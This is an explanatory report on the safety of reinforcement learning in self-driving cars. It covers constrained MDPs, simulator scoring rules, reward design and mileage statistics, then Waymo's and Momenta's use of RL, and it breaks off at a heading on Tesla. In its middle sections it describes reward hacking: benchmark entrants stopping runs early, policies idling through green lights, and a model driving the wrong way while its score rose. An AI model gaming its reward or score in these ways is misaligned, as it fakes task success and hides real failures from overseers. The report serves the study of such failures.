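# Self-driving cars as a test case for the safety of reinforcement learning

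## Why driving is used to test reinforcement learning safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. It suits problems like driving, where nobody can write down the right action for every situation. A wrong action in traffic can also kill someone. For about a decade, researchers have used driving, mostly in simulators, to study whether a program that learns by trial and error can be safe both while it learns and afterwards. The question now matters outside research, because cars whose software learned partly in this way carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

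### States, actions and rewards

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning with a small experiment. The researchers trained a two-seat electric car to keep its lane on 250 metres of private road, with a safety driver on board. At each step the program received a *state*, which consisted of the image from one forward camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The program then returned an *action*, which was a steering angle and a target speed. The *reward* was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward for an attempt was roughly the distance covered by then. The *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions, was a small neural network, which training adjusted to increase the total reward.

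The network began with random settings. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions over the route. After 11 training attempts and 15 minutes, the best learned policy drove the whole route without any. Speeds stayed below 10 km/h, and the team discarded attempts in which the car met other drivers who wanted to use the road, so the experiment tested only whether a car can learn this way at all. Kendall and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in their reward. A program rewarded for distance alone may come to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain. Interventions also become rarer as the driving improves, which leaves the program less to learn from.

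This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

### What a safety budget permits

In that formulation a crash differs from a slow trip only in the size of the number. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman introduced in 1999. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, the designer adds a second number, the *cost*, which stands for harm or danger, and looks for the policy π that solves

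maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward and c is the cost at step t, E is the average over all trips the policy might produce, and d is the cost budget. Many algorithms enforce the constraint by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. They raise λ while the policy exceeds the budget and lower it when the policy is under budget.

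*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing such algorithms on simulated driving, assigns a cost of 1 to any step where the car hits something or leaves the road, and 0 to every other step. The budget is 0.1 for most of the algorithms. If a collision ends the trip and nothing is discounted, a policy that crashes on every tenth trip and drives the other nine perfectly meets the constraint. So does a policy whose crashes all involve cyclists, or all happen at one junction, as long as the average over all trips stays within budget. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, the value in the toolkit, a collision at the hundredth step adds only about 0.37 to the sum, and one at the three-hundredth about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues concede that a constraint on the average "inevitably allows some unsafe roll-outs" (simulated trips).

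A designer can set stricter limits by requiring a minimum distance to other vehicles at every step, capping the probability that a trip ends in failure, or capping the average cost over the worst few per cent of trips. Kushwaha and colleagues note that per-step limits are much harder to satisfy by learning, and that in practice many systems enforce them with a separate component outside the learned policy. Setting d to zero would require violations to have no chance of occurring, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only in that case. But no finite number of trips without violations can establish that the true average is zero, and the average covers only the traffic in one simulator or dataset.

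### Imitation first, reinforcement afterwards

Most developers of camera-based driving policies now begin with *imitation learning* rather than random settings. They train a network on recorded human driving until it reproduces what the driver did. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why this is usually not enough. Small errors compound. A car that drifts slightly off centre meets a view that the recordings rarely contain, errs a little more, and may end up off the road. Good drivers seldom need to recover from such positions, so the recordings contain few examples of how to do it. The measure of error is also crude, because a smooth path and one full of needless braking can be equally close to the human driver's path.

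*Post-training* is further training after the initial training, and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to do it. The policy generates several trajectories, and a scoring rule scores each one for collisions, road-keeping, comfort and progress. The update then makes the higher-scoring trajectories more likely, often with a penalty for straying far from a reference policy. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports an early large test, with a policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, and adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the hardest ones by over 38 per cent. This is a relative reduction on selected scenarios, so converting it to a failure rate per mile would require knowing how often such scenarios occur.

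Because errors compound, the testing method also matters. In *open-loop* testing, the policy makes plans from recorded driving data, and those plans don't affect what happens in the recording. In *closed-loop* testing, a real or simulated car carries out the plan, so its actions affect what it observes next. Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors, the reactions of other road users or the ability to recover.

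### The vehicle around the policy

A policy is one part of a car. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary. Its levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and it reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to monitor the surroundings and be ready to take over at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. The levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may operate at different levels on the same journey. The crash record of a Level 2 feature reflects the combined performance of the software and its human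 supervisor, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises a draft United Nations regulation that requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A safety claim applies only within the ODD, and a company can exclude conditions its cars handle badly, such as snow.

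Engineers also distinguish a system's performance, meaning how well it did on some test, from its *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that it will be acceptably safe in use. A high benchmark score does not provide that confidence. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, sketched what an assurance argument for a learning system would need. Before any evidence is gathered, someone has to define the system, its environment, and what level of risk is acceptable to whom. The evidence then has to show that the system is operating safely, that it can change its behaviour without creating new hazards, and that it can otherwise enter a fail-safe state. The argument should also cover the choice of reward and cost, because an over-protective cost loses the benefit of learning and a lenient one raises the risk.

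### Why researchers chose driving

Driving requires long series of decisions around people who react to them. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses the example of a double merge, in which vehicles enter a short stretch of road from both sides and some must cross to the other side before it ends. A car making ten decisions a second makes about 250 in one attempt, and every gap it takes or declines changes what the other vehicles do. A policy that always gives way may never get across in dense traffic. The car therefore has to make progress while staying safe, and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses the tension between these two requirements.

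Driving accidents cause physical harm, which rules out learning by ordinary trial and error. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, consider that method unsuitable for machines whose failures have real consequences. Accidents are also too rare to learn from. If a policy has an accident with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to see one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use overtaking as an example. If an accident carries a penalty r, accidents lower the expected reward by only p times r. Unless r is far larger than 1/p, training can favour a reckless policy that completes more overtakes. With a target of one accident in a billion attempts, the penalty has to exceed a billion, and the reward then varies so much between samples that its expected value is hard to estimate.

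Simulators are cheap and avoid the danger, though they help less with the rarity. CARLA, an open-source simulator, provides city streets, motorways, weather, traffic and simulated sensors, along with the exact position of every object. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 peer-reviewed papers that used CARLA, and lists transfer to real roads and safety guarantees among the open problems. Companies and universities have also released large sets of recorded driving. A real test vehicle, by contrast, needs a safety driver and a permit, which most academic groups cannot easily get. Convenience is part of the reason driving became a standard test, and it has skewed the published evidence heavily towards simulation.

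Driving has a human safety record to compare against, which most tasks lack. Fortune (2016) cited US figures of 32,028 deaths and 2.29 million injuries in 2013, against about 3 trillion miles of driving a year, or roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. This rate is crude because it mixes drunk and sober drivers, old and new cars, and every kind of road, but it is precise enough to estimate how much driving it would take to demonstrate safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million by then.

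Finally, regulators require evidence that automated driving systems are safe. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They may use simulation, track tests and road trials, but virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. Research on safety in simulation could therefore contribute to the evidence manufacturers submit, though regulators could reject it.

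### From an empty track to reconstructed streets

In 2007 Martin Riedmiller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a real car to follow a GPS track in an area without obstacles. Kendall and colleagues, who also trained a real car, describe this as the closest work to their own. Neither car had to learn to deal with other traffic. When researchers turned to traffic, they moved the learning into simulation. For a double merge in 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the car's intentions, such as which vehicles to let through, and left the path to a planner with safety limits that training could not change.

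Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross a junction over 20,000 attempts, while a prediction module blocked any action whose forecast path overlapped another vehicle's. They recorded no collisions during training. They then tested the policy on a real car turning left at an unsigned T-junction in Mountain View, California. The protection depended on other drivers behaving roughly as the module predicted and on none of them being hostile.

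By 2022 the field had toolkits such as SafeRL-Kit, and researchers were turning to policies that start from recordings of human driving. *Lao Siji* (November 2026), a paper on post-training in reconstructed scenes, reports that most post-training methods for policies that drive directly from sensor data still use logged situations. Methods that let the policy act and learn from the consequences either give it information about the scene that a camera would not supply or show it camera views rebuilt from recordings. Both kinds need very large numbers of simulated trips.

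### How far the lessons travel

Driving is an unusually convenient test of safety for reasons unrelated to the learning method. Exposure can be counted in miles, hours or trips, and a collision has a time and a place. Millions of people drive on the same roads, so the system can be compared with human drivers, and an operator can limit the conditions in which it runs. Kushwaha and colleagues list hospital treatment, power grids and finance among the other uses of safe reinforcement learning, but few of these share all the advantages. A dosing policy can be measured across patients and compared with doctors, but a death may come weeks after the decision and have several causes. A grid controller may run only one grid, which has too few blackouts to estimate a rate.

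Training methods transfer between driving and other fields more easily than safety evidence does. Yang and colleagues observe that much of the reinforcement learning now used for driving comes from the training of large language models. But a general-purpose language model has no agreed unit of use comparable to the mile, and no ODD limits what people ask of it. A low crash rate on mapped city streets would therefore be weak evidence that the same training method is safe for a language model. A failure on the road would be more useful as a warning, because the same failure would be harder to notice and count in most other settings.

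## What counts as a failure and how rare it must be

A failure rate is a count of failures divided by an amount of driving. Simulator designers, reward designers and road regulators have made different choices about what to count and over what distance, so the same drive can be safe by one measure and a failure by another.

### Scoring a simulated drive

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presented a driving simulator with a safe reinforcement learning task in which broken-down vehicles and traffic cones are placed at random on the road. Each time step in a collision adds 1 to the trip's cost, much as in the toolkit that Zhang and colleagues tested on MetaDrive, and the trip continues after a crash. The cost depends on how long a collision lasts, not on how much harm it does. Scraping a kerb for ten steps adds ten times as much as a single-step impact with another car, whatever the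 speed, and running a red light adds nothing. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which tested a new learning method on MetaDrive, describes the resulting policy as safe, although its cost averaged 2.2 per trip.

The public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator grades a whole route. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a route scores

driving score = R × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

where R is the percentage of the route completed, each p is the penalty factor for one type of infraction, and n is the number of times it happened. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A collision does not end the route, though 180 seconds without any action does.

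Suppose one car finishes its route but hits a pedestrian. It scores 100 × 0.50 = 50. Another car meets a situation it cannot handle and stops safely after 45 per cent of the route. With no other penalties it scores 45, so it ranks below the car that hit someone. The same is true of any safe stop before the halfway point.

Under the formula, a car could also score higher by stopping early on purpose. If a car commits k infractions per full route at an even rate, and each multiplies its score by p, then stopping after a fraction x of the route scores 100 · x · p^(kx), which is highest at x = 1/(k ln(1/p)). A car that would hit ten vehicles over the full route does best by stopping after about 20 per cent of it, scoring 7.2 instead of the 0.6 it would get for finishing. CARLA reports that entrants worked this out and began ending their own runs early, and it changed the formula in March 2025.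 The best entry under the old rules scored only 6.8 out of 100, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* divides the percentage of the route completed by 1 + Σ c·n, where n is the number of infractions of each type. The coefficient c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object and 0.40 for running a red light. The car with ten collisions now scores higher by finishing (12.5) than by stopping a fifth of the way along (8.3). One pedestrian collision still halves the score, so the comparison between 50 and 45 is unchanged. Repeat collisions now reduce the score less than they did before. A completed route with two pedestrian collisions scores 33, up from 25.

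Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, kept the older method of multiplying penalties but shortened the routes to about 150 metres, with one difficult situation on each. There are five routes for each of 44 kinds of situation, 220 in all. They argued that a few infractions on a long route outweigh everything else in the score. A car that completes 90 per cent of a route scores 90 with no red-light violations, 63 with one and 44.1 with two. They also report a *success rate*, the share of routes that a car finishes in time without any infraction. The table applies these rules to six drives.

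| Drive | CARLA 2.0 and Bench2Drive driving score | CARLA 2.1 driving score | Bench2Drive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes with no infraction | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Finishes, runs one red light | 70 | 71 | No |
| Finishes, hits one vehicle | 60 | 59 | No |
| Finishes, hits one pedestrian | 50 | 50 | No |
| Finishes, hits two pedestrians | 25 | 33 | No |
| Stops safely after 45 per cent | 45 | 45 | No |

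The success rate removes the perverse ranking, but only by treating a pedestrian collision, a missed stop sign and a safe stop as equally bad. It is also debatable whether slow driving is a failure. Jia and colleagues complain that heavy penalties in the driving score encourage excessive caution. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of running Bench2Drive. One multiplies the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction, while the other reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. The Hydra-NeXt model scored 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.86 without it.

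*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The policy sees real sensor data once and commits to a four-second plan. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The result is the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same formula:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

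NC stands for "no collision". It is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC, drivable-area compliance, falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. If either term is 0, the score for the whole scene is 0. The other three terms are combined in a weighted average. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. TTC, time to collision, is 1 unless the car comes within a set number of seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfort limits.

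In a single NAVSIM scene, a plan that makes no progress but keeps its distance and brakes gently scores 7/12, or 0.58, while a plan that hits a pedestrian scores 0. But NAVSIM averages scores over scenes, so progress can again make up for collisions. A planner that causes one collision in every hundred scenes loses at most 0.01 from its average, and it can recover that by making about 2.4 percentage points more progress in all the others.

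NAVSIM's at-fault rule narrows the definition further by excluding some collisions, such as those in which the car is standing still, because recorded traffic cannot brake for it. NAVSIM also leaves out scenes in which the human driver's own path scored below 0.8, to remove faulty labels and ensure that a good solution exists. A later extended score adds driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights as gates. Wang and colleagues explain that it also waives a penalty wherever the human driver broke the same rule.

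### Counting failures on the road

The available counts from public roads reflect the performance of the whole vehicle and, during testing, of the safety driver as well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses the reports California required from companies testing there on disengagements, when the system gives up control or the safety driver takes over. Miles per disengagement does not account for how difficult the driving was, which software release the car was running, or what would have happened without the intervention. A cautious safety driver also takes over early, which lowers the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision. Knox and colleagues suggest reading the two figures together.

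Crashes are harder to argue about, and analysts usually sort them by severity: any contact, a police-reported crash, an injury, or a death. More severe outcomes are rarer, but there is less doubt about whether they happened.

A car can also break traffic law without hitting anything, for example by running a red light at an empty junction. The same behaviour could kill someone at a busier hour. The count includes only violations that the company, a police officer or a camera detects, so it depends partly on how closely the cars are monitored.

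A safety defect is a dangerous fault in the design or software. Every vehicle with that design has the fault, including those that have never crashed. Counting defects per mile would make little sense, since one defect may affect a whole fleet from its first day on the road.

### Rewards that tolerate crashes

A formula that ranks a collision above a safe stop does limited damage if researchers use it only to compare finished systems. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines what the policy learns, so a similar flaw can train a car to collide when it could have stopped safely.

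Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for a reward function. Four of the checks detect definite flaws: unsafe *shaping*, meaning extra points for a way of driving rather than for its outcome; ranking two trips differently from how people would; accepting more risk than people would; and a loophole that a policy can learn to exploit. The other four detect warning signs: an outcome that the reward omits, an outcome that it counts twice, a reward tuned by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably, and an incomplete published description.

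At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

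Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Nine reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate both totals, and seven of them gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

They then calculated how rarely a policy would have to crash before driving became worth more than staying parked. A simple case shows how this works. Let a completed route earn 1, spread evenly over the distance, and let a crash carry a penalty K. A trip that crashes halfway earns 0.5 − K, and a parked car earns 0. If a fraction q of trips end in such a crash, driving and parking are worth the same when

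(1 − q) + q(0.5 − K) = 0, so that (1 − q)/q = K − 0.5.

Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to the distance it drives, and a crash halfway along a route carries a penalty equal to the reward for K completed routes. The rewards and penalty balance when the car completes K − 0.5 routes per crash, or K route lengths including the half-route before the crash. With a penalty worth ten routes, driving therefore breaks even at one crash every ten route lengths. If routes are 10 km long, a designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes needs a penalty worth at least 10,000 completed routes.

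All nine published reward functions set a lower safety standard than the driving of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, based on a rough estimate of such a driver's crash rate. Even the strictest would score a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver above a parked car. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards. MetaDrive's ordinary reward, which is separate from its safety cost, has the same weakness. It gives about one point per metre and deducts five for a crash, so a car that crashes after 100 metres scores roughly 95 points more than a parked one.

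A practical reason for lenient penalties is that an untrained policy crashes constantly and may learn not to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. Most developers now start from imitation, which makes the first remedy easier. Neither remedy removes the estimation problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found with huge penalties for rare accidents.

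### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing what the designer intended. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal test by Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the policy for correctly maximising the reward it was given. The early stops on CARLA's leaderboard were reward hacking by people.

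*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some policies trained with the reward from Roach, a widely used CARLA policy, learned to sit through green lights. The reward included points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so these policies collected more points by waiting for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights.

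Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for subtler cases in policies trained on the PDM score or something close to it. The original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. The researchers built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score measures, with one of each pair on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way cars travelled 8.8 metres against traffic on average, and the mean difference in score was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

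Training appears to have exploited this gap. After reinforcement learning, the PDM score of the smaller version of a model called ReCogDrive rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. Its plans also became rougher, with average peak acceleration rising from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². This had little effect on the score, because the simulator's controller smooths each plan before it is measured, and the comfort term only checks whether the result stays within limits. Another model, NoRD, improved on both its score and its direction compliance, so a blind spot in the reward allows worse driving but does not always lead to it. Zhu and colleagues note that NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

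### Attempts to repair the reward

Most driving rewards are still designed by hand. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes the usual practice as combining terms for speed, lane tracking and collision avoidance according to expert intuition. Delavari and colleagues report that some rewards include a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a stationary car would also receive.

Jaeger and colleagues based the reward almost entirely on route completion. A whole route is worth 100 points, so waiting at a light earns nothing extra. Minor violations such as speeding reduce the points for that stretch, and a collision ends the trip and deducts 1 more point. This closes the green-light loophole, and a policy that can finish without a crash always earns more by doing so. But the reward fails the parked-car test, because an unsafe policy can still earn more by driving than by staying parked.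 A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and staying parked earns none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the deduction small on purpose, so that a policy early in training would not learn to stay parked.

Using strict gates as the reward causes a different problem. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested training directly on the extended PDM score, in which any gate violation reduces the reward to zero. A plan that narrowly breaks a rule then gets the same reward as a disastrous one, and the paper reports that learning became unstable. Adding missing terms to the score is more straightforward, but it works only for omissions somebody has noticed. Zhu and colleagues examined a method that searches for high-scoring plans and found that direction compliance fell under the original score but rose slightly under the version that scores it.

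*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot realistically apply the checks from Knox and colleagues by hand in a domain as complex as driving. It found no other general framework for validating rewards and calls for automatic ones, perhaps starting from software that generates dangerous scenarios. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a handmade reward. People compare pairs of the policy's trips, the method adjusts the reward to match their preferences, and the cycle repeats. On test problems designed to provoke reward hacking, this did better than learning a reward from scratch. Knox and colleagues had already pointed out that nobody can confirm a learned reward is right without knowing the true one, though their ranking and risk checks would at least catch gross errors.

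They also suggest stating every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. American drivers average about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the risk of death would cost about 13 cents a mile. This would replace arbitrary weights with published ones, but it would put a price on deaths without setting an upper limit on them.

### What driving without a failure can show

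Once there is an agreed definition of failure, the remaining question is how much driving is enough. Suppose a fleet covers n miles without a failure, and assume that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate λ per mile. The chance of a clean record is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

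e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

In their 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. A fleet must drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to put the upper limit on its death rate at that benchmark. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites this figure from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

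If one death occurs during the test, the upper limit on the death rate becomes about 4.74/n, and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If its true death rate is 20 per cent lower, the fleet would need about 5 billion miles to distinguish that difference from random variation, according to a normal approximation. Even then, a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would pass only about half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on this approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes separate limits for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters most for small fleets. About 43 deaths would be expected over 5 billion miles, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

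By the same bound, even a policy that completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes without an infraction could have a true failure rate as high as 3/220, or 1.4 per cent of routes. At 150 metres a route, that is one failure every 11 km. The routes are deliberately difficult, so this figure does not convert into a rate for ordinary driving. The bound also assumes that the routes are a random sample, but developers can test on the same 220 repeatedly.

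### Software updates and milder outcomes

The usual mileage calculation assumes one system with a constant failure rate. The blog Driverless Future points out that a software update can change that rate. Strictly, the count of miles starts again from zero for the new version.

If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month, installs new software every month and goes 28 months without a death, its 280 million miles meet the RAND figure only for the average death rate across all 28 versions. The current version has driven only 10 million miles, and on those alone its death rate could be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human figure. To count the older miles towards the current version's record, the company needs separate evidence that the updates made nothing worse. Engineers may be able to show which situations a change to a rule-based component affects. This is harder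 for a neural network, because further training can alter its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. A company that moves to a new city also needs separate evidence before it can count its older miles there, even if the software stays the same.

Less severe outcomes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. RAND put reported injuries in 2013 at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 for every death. A fleet with no reported injuries needs only 3.9 million miles to show a rate below that. Ten million miles is too few to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, but it can be enough for injuries. A fleet with two or fewer reported injuries in that distance would have an upper limit of at most 63 per 100 million miles. Paddock, whom Fortune quoted as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, was therefore too pessimistic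 about injuries. Police-reported crashes are even more frequent than injuries, and near misses and red-light violations can be numerous enough to compare one software version with the next.

Using milder outcomes to measure safety means assuming that they predict severe ones. For human drivers, the ratio of injuries to deaths comes from long records, which include drunk driving, speeding and unworn seat belts. That ratio may not hold for an automated fleet, which might avoid most low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise a person lying in the road. Its injury rate would then look excellent for many millions of miles before the deaths showed up.

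## Company accounts of reinforcement learning in cars on the road

Several companies now use reinforcement learning to train software that drives on public roads. They do this in simulation, usually after the network has learned from recorded driving. Their blog posts, release notes, financial filings and applications to regulators show fairly clearly at which stage they use reinforcement learning, but give almost no measurements of what it contributes.

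### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its robotaxis carry passengers with no human supervising at the wheel, and have driven more than 200 million miles this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the fullest account of how the company trains them. Waymo starts with a *foundation model*, a large neural network that it trains broadly and then adapts to several jobs. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead when the lanes are clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

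Waymo adapts this model into three systems. The Driver is the policy, the Simulator generates the traffic and sensor data for virtual drives, and the Critic flags and scores poor driving. Each starts as a large "teacher" network, which is too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Waymo therefore trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce what each teacher does, which is called *distillation*.

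Waymo uses reinforcement learning in what it calls the inner loop, where the Driver acts inside the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo does not specify whether this loop trains the teacher, the student or both. This matters because a student copies its teacher imperfectly. If only the teacher were trained this way, no penalty would have corrected the student's copying errors.

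Waymo built its latest simulator model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can reroute a recorded drive, add other road users or change the weather with a text prompt, and the model produces matching camera and lidar data. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can also generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. These scenes are the hardest to check because there is no real drive to compare them with. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported doubts about the ground truth behind such worlds. Waymo pointed to its road safety record and internal benchmarks. Its rival Waabi cited a 99.7 per cent "realism score" from its own paired tests of how its software drives in simulation and on the road.

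The simulated road users may also be trained with reinforcement learning. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to fine-tune models of other road users and improved the models' collision rate on a public Waymo challenge. This was a research result and does not establish what the production Simulator uses.

Waymo's outer loop starts with records of the fleet's driving on the road. The Critic flags poor driving in these records, and Waymo generates better alternatives to add to the training data. It then tests the changes in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that they worked. Waymo releases the new Driver only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. This report covers the criteria for that decision later, with safety cases. Driverless miles now far outnumber manually driven ones in Waymo's data, so the Driver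 increasingly learns from its own past driving.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a separate validation layer in the car checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision. Waymo also describes this layer as AI-based and says it incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning. It does not explain how the learned parts and the fixed limits work together. Their relationship affects how far the mathematics of runtime checks, which a later section covers, applies to this layer.

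### Momenta's R6 and R7

Momenta is a Chinese company that supplies driver-assistance software to carmakers. *Major NOA Supplier Momenta Files for Hong Kong IPO* (Zhang, 2026) classes the company's main product as Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it. Momenta's R6 model first appeared in a production car in August 2025. *Momenta Delivers In-House BMC 7X Chip for Vehicle Deployment* (ChinaEVHome, 2025) describes the model as based on reinforcement learning. Momenta (2026) says R6 draws on more than 100 million selected driving samples and improves through rewards.

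Its successor, R7, adds a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Momenta's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes three layers. In pre-training, the network learns from recorded driving to predict what happens next. In simulation, it predicts how the surroundings would change if the car acted differently. In the reinforcement learning layer, the system practises in those predicted scenes over millions of simulations, receiving rewards and penalties.

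Momenta's statements do not always agree. A press release headline in March 2026 described R6 as taking assisted driving "beyond human limits". The August filing says in one place that reinforcement learning ultimately enables performance beyond that of human drivers, and in another that R7, the newer model, "will have the potential" to surpass human driving. In April, Momenta (2026) announced that R7 had entered mass production, but the filing gives the third quarter as the start of its deployment in mass-produced cars. The filing also reports that R7 improved on R6 by "up to approximately 25 times" in certain safety scenarios in internal tests. It does not name the scenarios or give the underlying failure rates, and the figure is the best result among them.

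Momenta plans to reduce the human's role. It and SAIC Audi have announced a Level 3 system for the Audi E7X that will use R7, and Momenta expects to install Level 3 functions in production cars in 2027 if the law allows (Momenta, 2026). Momenta also holds a licence for driverless demonstration rides in part of Shanghai and planned to put R7 into robotaxis by the end of 2026.

### Tesla's learned simulator

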